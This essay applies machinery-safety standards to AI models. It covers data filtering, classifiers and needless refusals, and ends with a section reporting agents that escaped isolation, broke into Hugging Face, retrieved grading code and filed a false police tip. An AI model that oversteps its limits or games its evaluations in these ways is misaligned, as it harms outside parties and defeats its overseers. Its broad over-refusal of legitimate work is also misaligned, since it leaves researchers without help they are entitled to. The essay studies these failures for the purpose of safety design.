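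Even the link between a benchmark score and a success rate can be weak. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for ransom negotiations, so they used Cybench, whose cryptography tasks at least indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the data. They acknowledged that the size of a ransom is probably only weakly related to scores on either benchmark.

A better test can narrow this gap. Anterola and colleagues prefer a simulated company network that an AI has to take over in 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. But a 60 percent success rate on one simulated network doesn't establish the chance of success against a real bank. The score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Raising that amount tenfold improved results by up to 59 percent.

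### The dispute over numerical thresholds

American aviation regulators limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that AI regulators could set and enforce similar limits if developers estimated risk in numbers. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If researchers use a risk model to predict a tenfold increase in damage and the damage does not rise, they know that something in the model was wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" help attackers is hard to disprove.

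Anterola and colleagues also argue that because AI companies describe their danger levels in different words, outsiders can't easily tell whether two companies are equally strict, and competition gives each company a reason to match the least strict. A common limit expressed as expected harm would, they argue, make the companies comparable. They use $1 billion as a reference point, a figure from California's and New York's laws on frontier AI.

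Critics reply that such a number would seem much more certain than it is. Khutsishvili's objection that people cannot reliably assign probabilities to what these models will do applies most strongly here. In the fraud example, an assessor could choose a defensible value for every input and arrive at either $25,000 or $236 million. A company that wanted to release its model would have an incentive to choose values that produce the lower figure. The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it seems, because a person misusing a model, unlike a cracked turbine blade, can switch methods in response to safeguards.

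The choice of threshold can matter as much as the estimate. The Californian law's $1 billion threshold applies to damage from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the added harm from all incidents in a year, a mismatch they acknowledge. That threshold is only 0.2 percent of their $500 billion starting figure, so almost any noticeable help to criminals would push the added harm past it. No one could check afterwards whether a model had added $1 billion to a total that might be $100 billion or $1 trillion. The argument that numerical estimates can be proved wrong therefore holds for a tenfold increase but not for an increase near the proposed limit.

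Another objection is that splitting the problem into small questions and multiplying the answers as fixed factors hides disagreement among experts. They may agree on the chance of each step in an attack but disagree about the total damage, because some expect a profitable attack to draw in more criminals and others expect victims to improve their defences. Supporters of this method can answer that a single question about total damage hides even more disagreement, since each expert may be imagining a different attack. Researchers could ask both kinds of question and investigate where the answers differ.

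The history of nuclear power gives some support to each side. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents. Its overall figures were unreliable, but its breakdown of the causes was useful. Critics said the study understated the uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small leak and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important contributors to risk.

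The critics are right about pass marks, at least for now, but numbers are more dependable for comparing safeguards, which is how ISO suggests using them. Suppose identity checks would halve the share of people who try the investment scam, while a warning to victims would cut the harm per success by a quarter. The checks reduce the added harm by 50 percent and the warning by 25 percent, whether each success costs $40,000 or $118,000, because an error in a shared input changes both estimates by the same proportion. The same error can change whether the added harm falls within a limit of $5 million. With the checks in place, that harm is $3 million at the lower cost per success and about $8.9 million at the higher one.

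Anterola and colleagues propose requiring a company to strengthen its safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, even if the dollar estimate of harm later changes. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit.

Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events that must not happen. A provider could likewise rank frauds by estimated harm and set a fixed rule for biological weapons, such as withholding a model that gives novices substantial help in making them. It would not first need to estimate how many novices would try.

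## Design, safeguards and instructions, in that order

When a machine's risk is too high, ISO prescribes a fixed order for reducing it, called the three-step method. The designer first changes the machine itself to remove the hazard or make it less dangerous (*inherently safe design*). The designer then adds guards and protective devices for the hazards that remain (*safeguarding*). The designer turns to warnings, signs and the manual (*information for use*) only after those two steps.

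EU law makes this order binding, and the European Commission calls it one of the most important requirements of the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer must take every possible design measure before relying on guards, and use every possible guard before relying on warnings. Which measures count as possible depends on the state of the art.

### Why the order is fixed

ISO bases the order on what happens to machines in use. A feature built into the machine is likely to keep working, but even a well-designed guard can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. Only a design change can remove a hazard altogether. If a maker replaces a flammable hydraulic fluid with a non-flammable one, nobody has to do anything to keep it from catching fire. If the maker keeps the flammable fluid and shields the hot parts near it, the protection lasts only as long as the shield. A sign forbidding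 naked flames protects people only if everyone nearby reads and obeys it.

Under ISO's 2025 draft, designers estimating risk must also take into account that training, supervision and protective equipment are less reliable than proven technical measures.

The work platform from the earlier grid shows all three steps applied to one hazard, overturning. The designer can start with a base whose shape and weight make the platform stable. Stabilisers come second, because the Commission classes them as protective measures. A label telling the crew to use the stabilisers comes last. It would do little to stop a crew from leaving them folded in to change a single lamp, since that crew already knows the rule. A device that prevents the machine from operating until the stabilisers are in position, as described in the Commission's guide, is a better solution.

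The guide gives other examples of preventing misuse by technical means. A device can prevent operators from overloading a lifting machine, or stop a vehicle from moving when the driver is not at the controls. A maker can restrict certain controls to authorised people, or design parts that fit only the correct way. Warnings then cover the foreseeable misuse that these measures cannot entirely prevent.

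### Sorting the measures for AI models

Most protective measures for AI models have a recognisable counterpart on a machine.

| Measure for a model | Machine counterpart | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Non-flammable hydraulic fluid | Design |
| Withholding tools or autonomy | Lower speed or power | Design |
| Not releasing the model | Not selling the machine | Design, with reservations |
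| Training the model to refuse | A guard in front of the blade | Safeguarding |
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | An interlock | Safeguarding |
| Account checks | A key switch for authorised staff | Safeguarding |
| Monitoring and bans | An emergency stop | Complements safeguarding |
| Usage policies, model documentation, warnings | The manual and signs | Information for use |

Some of these placements are debatable. A trained refusal works like a guard, though one could call it inherently safe design because it is part of the model's weights and needs no separate device. The refusal stands between a person and a dangerous ability that the model still has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that even techniques meant to resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer.

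Leaving a tool out entirely is a design measure. An assistant with no way to send email cannot send a fraudulent email. If the assistant can send email and a second program checks each message first, that check is a safeguard. The provider can rely on the tool's absence only in configurations it controls.

Withholding a model protects the public from misuse by strangers, but it does not make the model any safer. The hazard remains inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Releasing the model only to a few vetted users resembles the key switch, because anyone who gets hold of a key can use the ability.

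Monitoring can come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may let a provider ban the account before it receives many more. A machine's emergency stop has the same limitation, and ISO treats it as a complement to guards.

### Filtering the training data

The best-documented design measure for a language model is to keep it from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and trained on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

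Their filter first searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to keep them based on their content. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training set.

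The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Choosing the longest of the four answers on the published test was right 46 percent of the time, so they removed questions that models could guess. In a version where the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

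The filtered models also showed substantial resistance when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the best earlier methods had withstood, though O'Brien and colleagues note that it is not much training in absolute terms. They suspect that good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the comparatively harmless test collection cost its creators over $200,000.

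More recent work suggests that developers can make relearning harder still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted text at intervals during training, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Suppression trades off against how well the model predicts the text it is supposed to keep, but the trade-off improved as the models grew. Whether it keeps improving up to the size of a frontier model is unknown.

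Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. ESM3-open's data leaves out a large set of viral proteins. These models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, so the results for language models may not carry over to them.

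Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information given to it later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with web search could therefore find some of the information it lacks, although its user could have run the same search. A second technique, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the dangerous subject, helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

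Filtering also seems to remove facts better than tendencies. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data did not reliably get safer models, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any particular knowledge. If they are right, filtering is a reasonable measure against biological weapons but a poor one against fraud.

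### What classifiers block and what they cost

A classifier here is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic calls its classifiers *constitutional* because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

Anthropic tested its first generation of classifiers against 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, or attempts to get past the safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without classifiers, according to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models. Anthropic reports that the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different questions.

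*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A very light check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because the first check triggers a second one rather than a refusal, Anthropic can make it highly sensitive without annoying many users.

The new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. It needed a fortieth of the computing of an earlier prototype, which had itself cost about half as much again as the first generation. Starting from 23.7 percent, that works out as

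23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 = about 0.9%,

which agrees with Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1 percent.

The gain in security is harder to measure, because testers seldom succeed. They spent over 1,700 hours on the new system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets answers to all eight test questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the first generation, and two in 226,000 on the prototype. At the old rate they would have found about four in the prototype, so the improvement could be luck. A later version gave more convincing evidence, with five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, compared with nearly 11 at the old rate. But experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort.

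#### Who gets refused

Refusal rates vary widely between users, which an average of one in 2,000 does not show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general exam but 26 percent of those in a much harder set. At these rates, a research chemist could have had one question in four blocked, while a pupil might never have noticed the system. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer questions.

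A model that refuses more harmless requests does not necessarily stop more harmful ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 6.6 percent. For toxins, the rates were 82.8 and 76.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even refusing the toxins was of doubtful value in this test, because the purpose of screening is to check the sequence.

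#### Delay and privacy

Safeguards also take time. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful safety check in parallel with the model so that users do not have to wait. Part of an answer may then appear before the check has finished, much as a planer's blades keep turning for a few seconds after the door opens. OpenAI also monitors its Astra model's tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving, and this monitoring takes significant computing power.

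Monitoring for misuse can reduce customers' privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an alternative the company has since developed for businesses, in which the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer's staff normally do any human review. This gives customers more privacy, but the provider then depends on them to investigate suspicious cases.

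### What instructions can achieve

Usage policies, model documentation and warnings require few resources and never block a legitimate request, but their effect is the least well measured. Anthropic's June announcement gives figures for how often the classifiers intervene and how long testers attacked them, but none for how many users read or follow the usage policy.

The available evidence is indirect. Anthropic's usage policy did not stop the people behind the 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse, but nobody knows how many others it did stop. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, but the referrals did not prevent his death. One death cannot establish a failure rate, but it is a reason not to treat a warning as the main protection for someone in distress.

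Information works best for people who want to avoid harm but lack a fact they need. A patient who takes warfarin would probably heed a clear warning about ibuprofen. Deployers need information too. A tutoring company may not add its own protections for children if it assumes its provider's classifiers already protect them, when those classifiers only cover weapons and hacking. Instructions do almost nothing to prevent fraud, since the fraudster ignores them and the victim may never see them.

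The machinery rule also forbids using instructions to avoid adding safeguards. If a provider could have its assistant ask about other medicines before answering a question about painkillers, a disclaimer under every answer saying that the assistant does not give medical advice would not be a substitute.

### When the dangerous ability is the useful one

A saw has to cut, so its maker cannot make it safe by blunting the blade. Similarly, the dangerous ability in a general-purpose model is often the one people want, and removing it would remove the function. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of medical research that requires dangerous knowledge. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of a snake venom that make blood pressure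 crash.

Machinery law first requires the maker to reduce risk through design as far as possible, but not to give up the machine's purpose. A saw maker can keep the blade sharp while limiting its speed and placing the adjustment points away from it. A guard then covers as much of the blade as the cut allows. Similarly, calling an AI model's ability dual-use explains why the provider did not remove it entirely, but not why every user needs all of it.

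Separating the parts is much harder in a model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need such predictions, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. If such a skill comes from general reasoning about biology, leaving out the documents on one dangerous subject may not prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues' results do not settle whether it would, because they tested mainly factual knowledge in much weaker models, and the abilities they found undamaged were unrelated to the omitted subject, whereas a virologist would want to know about related ones.

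The strength of the objection depends on the hazard. Few users of a public assistant need detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious, and the possible harm is enormous, so removing that knowledge is defensible even if some researchers lose a useful tool. Programmers, however, need to find flaws in software every day. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has let the public use Fable to find such flaws but still redirects requests to write programs that exploit them. A classifier can try to separate the two kinds of request, which filtering the training data cannot do. For fraud, the objection is close to decisive. Removing fluent, friendly writing from a language model would leave little of the model, so the remaining design measures concern its tools, such as whether it can contact strangers or open accounts.

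A provider can also offer different versions to different people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model for everyone and giving only trusted users access to a database with the missing knowledge. The model's ability to use whatever it reads would then be useful, though it is a weakness elsewhere. The paper on protein models mentions another training technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it.

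Anthropic has so far taken a different approach and sells the same model under two names. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted. This was still the arrangement in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It avoids training a second model and lets researchers use the full one. But if Fable's classifiers miss a dangerous request, the model can respond with its full ability, whereas a filtered model would be less capable of helping.

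### How far providers follow the order

Anthropic's handling of Fable shows how one provider weighed design against safeguards. When Fable launched in June, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model and told users when it did so. Such rerouting, across all subjects, affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Security researchers complained that the cyber safeguards were just as broad. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who wrote that Fable refused "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post.

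In August, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related redirections by about 85 percent. Version 5.1, which came out on 1 September according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reduced cyber interventions per session by around 60 percent for users of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic checked that the new biology classifier still "generally" caught harmful requests, but the August announcement has no figure for how many it missed, so the benefit to users is much clearer than the effect on safety.

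Anthropic says it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. A strict machinery inspector would object, because under the Directive a maker moves to guards when it cannot sufficiently reduce the risk by design, and a design measure that delays the launch is still possible. In Anthropic's favour, a redirected request goes to a model with less of the dangerous ability, which is safer than relying on the stronger one to refuse, though the classifier must still recognise the request.

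Outsiders can't easily judge whether other providers did all they could at the first step. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Outsiders know more about classifiers, which have had far more public testing but are safeguards, the second step in machinery design.

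Safeguards arguably deserve more trust on a model than on a machine, because a provider that runs its own model can keep revising them after release. Anthropic, for example, retrained its biology classifier in a few weeks. But if a provider filtered too much or too little from the training data, it may have to train the model again. Being able to revise safeguards quickly is an advantage because adversaries change their methods.

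That advantage supports using good classifiers alongside design measures, but not in place of them. A classifier has to recognise every dangerous request, whereas leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model also protects against requests that nobody foresaw. For each severe hazard, a provider could record which design measures it considered, how much each would have hindered legitimate users, and why it adopted or rejected each one. A machine maker who leaves a blade exposed must be able to give the same kind of explanation.

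### The order when the weights are public

Anyone who runs their own copy of a public model can leave out the provider's classifiers, account checks and monitoring. This removes most of the safeguards in the second step, and the usage policy becomes a licence that the provider can hardly enforce. The provider also cannot withdraw the model in the way that Anthropic temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

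Trained refusals travel with the weights, but they are fragile. A company that trains a downloaded model further on its own harmless documents may accidentally weaken the model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found that harmless further training quickly made safeguards added after the original training ineffective, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

Almost all of the protection for a model with public weights therefore has to come from the first step, design. Filtering the training data can provide some of it when the danger comes from specific knowledge that most users don't need. When a severe danger comes from a general skill that the developer cannot separate from the rest of the model, the only remaining design measure is to keep the weights private.

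## Why users and AI agents get round safeguards

Workers often remove safeguards or switch them off. ISO 14119, the 2024 standard on interlocking devices, calls this *defeat*. The term covers any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that disables or bypasses an interlock. The objects listed include coins, adhesive tape, string and spare actuators. An actuator is the part on a guard door that the switch uses to detect whether the door is closed.

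### How often workers defeat safeguards

The best-known figure comes from a German study, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which estimates that people had permanently or temporarily defeated 37 percent of protective devices on machines. A press release from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, instead gives 37 percent as the share of stationary industrial machines affected, according to about 1,000 experts. Those experts were 940 people who filled in a questionnaire, mostly about metalworking firms. Around 35 percent of them were course participants from operations or management, not safety specialists. The firms' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

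The difference between machines and devices matters. Suppose every machine has three protective devices and workers have defeated 37 percent of all devices. If the defeated devices are spread at random, the share of machines with at least one is

1 − 0.63³ = about 75 percent.

If they are all on the same machines, the share is only 37 percent.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later German survey, conducted between 2020 and 2022, in which 839 people, most of them safety professionals, estimated the share of machines on which workers had defeated safeguards. Their average estimate was 27.2 percent, with safeguards defeated temporarily on 17.2 percent of machines and permanently on 10 percent. The survey counted something different from the earlier 37 percent figure and covered more industries, so the two figures do not show a fall. However, 57.3 percent of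 respondents thought the practice had become less common over the previous decade. For wood and metal firms, the English version gives 39.6 percent, but the German original, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6 percent, so one is presumably a misprint.

Estimates elsewhere differ. Agata Latała of Poland's Central Institute for Labour Protection, in slides published by Riga Stradiņš University, reports that 9.2 percent of devices in a Polish survey were permanently bypassed and 4.9 percent temporarily. Of the 500 firms she approached, 414 did not answer. British researchers studied computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator. According to HSE's report, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, managers, supervisors and operators all regarded defeating interlocks as normal. HSE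 warns that the study was small and may not apply to the whole industry.

All these figures are opinions rather than counts. Apfeld and colleagues judged that inspecting all the roughly 133,000 metalworking firms concerned would cost too much, and German accident statistics did not record defeated safeguards as a cause. The later survey recruited people through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so it probably attracted those who already cared about the problem and might overestimate it. The figures could just as easily be too low, since a worker can put a guard back before the safety specialist comes round. The survey respondents' answers also varied widely. The estimates are too rough to establish a trend, but even the lowest is high enough that a designer has to expect some buyers to defeat the safeguards.

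EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a summary by a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, to defeated safeguards.

### What workers gain

Most workers who defeat a safeguard want to get a job done. When Apfeld and colleagues asked an open question about why workers do this, 43 percent of the answers concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform, or raising production. In the later survey, 63.3 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which workers most often defeat safeguards. Just over half named setting up, and a similar share named repair. People doing these jobs usually need to watch parts move, which a closed door can prevent.

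Workers also defeat some kinds of safeguard more than others. In the same survey, 45.4 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9 percent said this of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

People also defeat safeguards on newer machines. Apfeld and colleagues collected detailed reports on 202 machines with defeated safeguards, and about half carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Some manufacturers set a bad example. In the later survey, 21.3 percent of respondents knew of manufacturers' staff defeating safeguards while installing or servicing a machine, and several reported machines that arrived with spare actuators.

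Managers often know that workers defeat safeguards. Respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected in firms where managers tolerated this at least sometimes, against 22.9 percent in firms where they did not. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but widespread defeat could also lead to tolerance, because managers who have bought machines that nobody can set up with the door shut have little choice but to allow it.

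### Removing the motive before adding obstacles

ISO's October 2025 draft of ISO 12100 requires designers, when estimating risk, to consider whether people can defeat a protective measure and what incentive they have to do so. The draft gives examples of such incentives, including that the measure slows production, is hard to use, or prevents a task altogether. A designer who assumes that everyone will keep an inconvenient guard door shut has therefore underestimated the risk.

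ISO 14119 adds a method for making interlocks less likely to be defeated. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a manufacturer's guide to the previous edition, explains that the designer starts with basic measures for choosing and fitting the device. The designer then looks for reasons people might defeat it and tries to remove them. If workers need to see the process, for example, a transparent guard may be enough. The designer makes defeat harder only if a motive remains, according to NHP's *Safety Systems Must Be Designed For Productivity* (2014), which also describes that edition. One way is to use a highly coded actuator, which ISO defines as one with more than 1,000 possible codes, so a spare from another machine is unlikely to work.

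This order makes sense because an obstacle doesn't remove the reason to defeat the safeguard. A worker who cannot set up the machine with the door closed still has to set it up, and has tools at hand that may get past the obstacle.

#### The German matrix on one task

Designers can use a matrix from the IFA, DGUV's research institute, to find the motives for getting round safeguards. ISO 14119 includes the method, and the institute now offers it as a free web application, which IFA's *MaSeM* describes. The assessor takes one safeguard at a time and goes through each task with someone who knows the machine. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) gives the scoring rules.

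The assessor first checks whether the machine's operating mode is permitted for the task, and whether the worker can do the task without defeating the safeguard. If either answer is no, the incentive is *high* and no further scoring is needed. Otherwise, the assessor imagines the machine without the safeguard and scores each advantage as 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear). The incentive is *present* if there is even a single +, and *low* if every score is 0.

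The table applies this to setting up a lathe, which spins a metal workpiece against a cutting tool. The worker has to watch the tool approach the metal. The three designs and their scores are invented.

| | Runs only with the door closed, and the window does not show the tool | Runs slowly with the door open while the worker holds two buttons | Runs a little faster, still at a safe speed, with one handheld control |
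|---|---|---|---|
| Mode permitted? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possible without defeat? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Faster work | Not scored | ++ | 0 |
| Better view | Not scored | 0 | 0 |
| Freer movement | Not scored | + | 0 |
| Incentive | High | Present | Low |

The third design scores 0 for speed on the assumption that the worker stops to measure after every movement, so full speed would save no time. The first design fails because, under DGUV's rules, a machine with a high incentive to bypass safeguards does not meet the Machinery Directive's basic requirements and should not carry the CE mark.

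DGUV does not allow assessors to average the results across tasks. If workers have a low incentive to defeat a lathe's interlock for nine tasks but a high one for setting up, the lathe's overall incentive is rated high. A worker who defeats the interlock to set up the machine may leave it defeated, and then nobody is protected during the other nine tasks.

The matrix identifies motives but cannot predict whether anyone will act on them, since that also depends on the people and the firm. Researchers in Quebec developed a broader tool for machines already in use, which lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, including management's attitude and workers' habits. In the trial reported in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), five safety practitioners applied the tool to 37 activities on 18 machines in four plants.

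Workers had bypassed safeguards in 20 of the 37 activities. The practitioners had picked machines on which they knew this happened, so the figure does not show how common bypassing is. The most frequent incentives concerned productivity, and they varied greatly between activities, which supports DGUV's rule against averaging. The practitioners gave the tool an overall satisfaction score of 82 percent, but the researchers did not test whether using it prevents accidents.

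### Needless refusals as a motive

An AI model's refusal can create the same kind of incentive. When a virologist working on a vaccine cannot get an answer about a pathogen, the safeguard prevents a legitimate task, as one did for the worker with the first lathe. She may reword the question, hide its purpose or give up. She may also switch to another company's model, or to one with public weights and no filters, an option a lathe operator seldom has. Her first provider then no longer sees what she asks or protects her from a wrong answer.

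The strength of this motive depends on how often people meet needless refusals. Anthropic's newer classifiers cause one in every 2,000 requests on average, so someone who sends 20 requests every working day would meet one about every 100 working days, which gives them little reason to look for a way round. But *BioFirewall* found a refusal rate of 37.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 on harmless biological sequences. At that rate, a laboratory that checked 20 such sequences a day would meet seven or eight refusals.

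DGUV's rule against averaging suits this problem well. A provider that followed it would divide legitimate use into tasks, measure needless refusals for each, and judge the safeguard by the worst result. By DGUV's reasoning, Anthropic removed part of the motive for getting round its biology classifier when it retrained the classifier to redirect fewer requests. Measurements of refusals and redirections do not show how many people had tried to get round the old classifier or how many stopped trying after the change.

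Users can also defeat safeguards meant to protect them from an agent. Suppose a programming agent asks for approval before every command, and a programmer gets 80 requests a day. After a week she approves them without reading, or switches them off. The matrix would show that this clearly saves her time and, for most commands, has no drawback she can see. A warning to read more carefully would do little. The provider could instead offer the equivalent of a proper setting-up mode on the lathe, by confining the agent to an isolated workspace where harmless commands need no approval and having it ask only when a command would affect something outside.

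### People who want what the safeguard blocks

Removing the motive to bypass a safeguard does not work on someone who intends harm. A worker wants a finished part and would accept a safe way to make it, but a person who asks a model for help with a poisoning wants exactly what the refusal is meant to prevent. The provider could remove that motive only by removing the protection, so it has to rely on obstacles, which ISO 14119 puts last, or on design measures such as leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model.

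Obstacles also stop working sooner on a model than on a machine. Someone has to bring a spare actuator to the machine, but a wording that gets past a refusal can spread online in an afternoon, and anyone can copy it. The wording is in effect what ISO calls a readily available object for everyone who uses the model.

Reducing needless refusals can still help reviewers find attempts by people who intend harm. Suppose a provider detects 1,000 attempts a day to get round a safeguard, 950 by people with legitimate tasks and 50 by people who intend harm. If better safeguards remove the motive for 85 percent of the legitimate users' attempts, about 143 of those remain, and the share of harmful attempts rises from 5 to 26 percent.

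The main objection to reducing needless refusals is that a provider cannot see users' intentions. Criminals can describe themselves as virologists, and a classifier that lets more virologists through may also let more impostors through. The objection is strongest for biological weapons, where a provider may reasonably accept some needless refusals. Account checks reduce the problem by giving real virologists a legitimate way to get access. Needless refusals are much harder to justify when a safeguard blocks something like reading a blog post about security, because the refusal gives little protection and teaches honest users to work around the system.

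Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, fits neither group. Neither refusing him less often nor treating him as an attacker would have been right. A provider could instead bring in human help when someone in distress keeps trying to get past a refusal.

### When the product gets round the restriction

In machinery safety, a person defeats the safeguard, but in 2026 two of the leading AI companies reported cases in which their own models defeated safeguards.

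In the larger incident, in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI says that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account in *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and it later became the subject of California's suit.

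In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, reported by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

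These events resemble the worker's shortcut in that the agent got round a restriction that stood in the way of finishing its task. An assessor could therefore use the German matrix on agents too, task by task. If an agent cannot finish a task within its restrictions, the incentive to get round them is high. "Incentive" here need only mean that training has rewarded finishing tasks, which makes the agent more likely to get round restrictions, whether or not it has motives in the human sense.

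The remedy would also start with the task. A developer can check that the agent can do the work within its restrictions, and can give it an acceptable way to stop, such as reporting that the task is impossible. The developer then has to reward that report in training, because otherwise the agent still has a reason to continue.

Reducing the incentive to get round safeguards will not always be possible. If METR is right about what the agents were trying to do in July, OpenAI could have reduced their incentive by telling them how it scored the evaluation, but that might have spoiled the test. Some evaluations also include tasks that are meant to be impossible, to find out how a model responds.

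Agents also differ from workers in ways that make obstacles more important. The risk of injury or dismissal limits how far most workers will go to save a few minutes, but nothing similar can be relied on to restrain an agent. One worker's trick may spread slowly through a factory, whereas hundreds of agents joined the same attack. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In machinery terms this is a design measure, which works whatever the agent's incentive, but it makes the evaluations less realistic.

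Detecting defeat matters as well. In DGUV's survey, 72.4 percent of respondents chose intelligent safeguards as the best way to prevent defeat. These include controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard. Two months passed before the Philadelphia police learned where the tip had come from, which suggests that developers of agents need such controls too.

### Misuse, malfunction or both

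ISO's definition of misuse covers only human behaviour, so the agents' conduct did not qualify. ISO 14119's definition of defeat does not mention a person, but the phrase "manually or by using readily available objects" clearly implies one.

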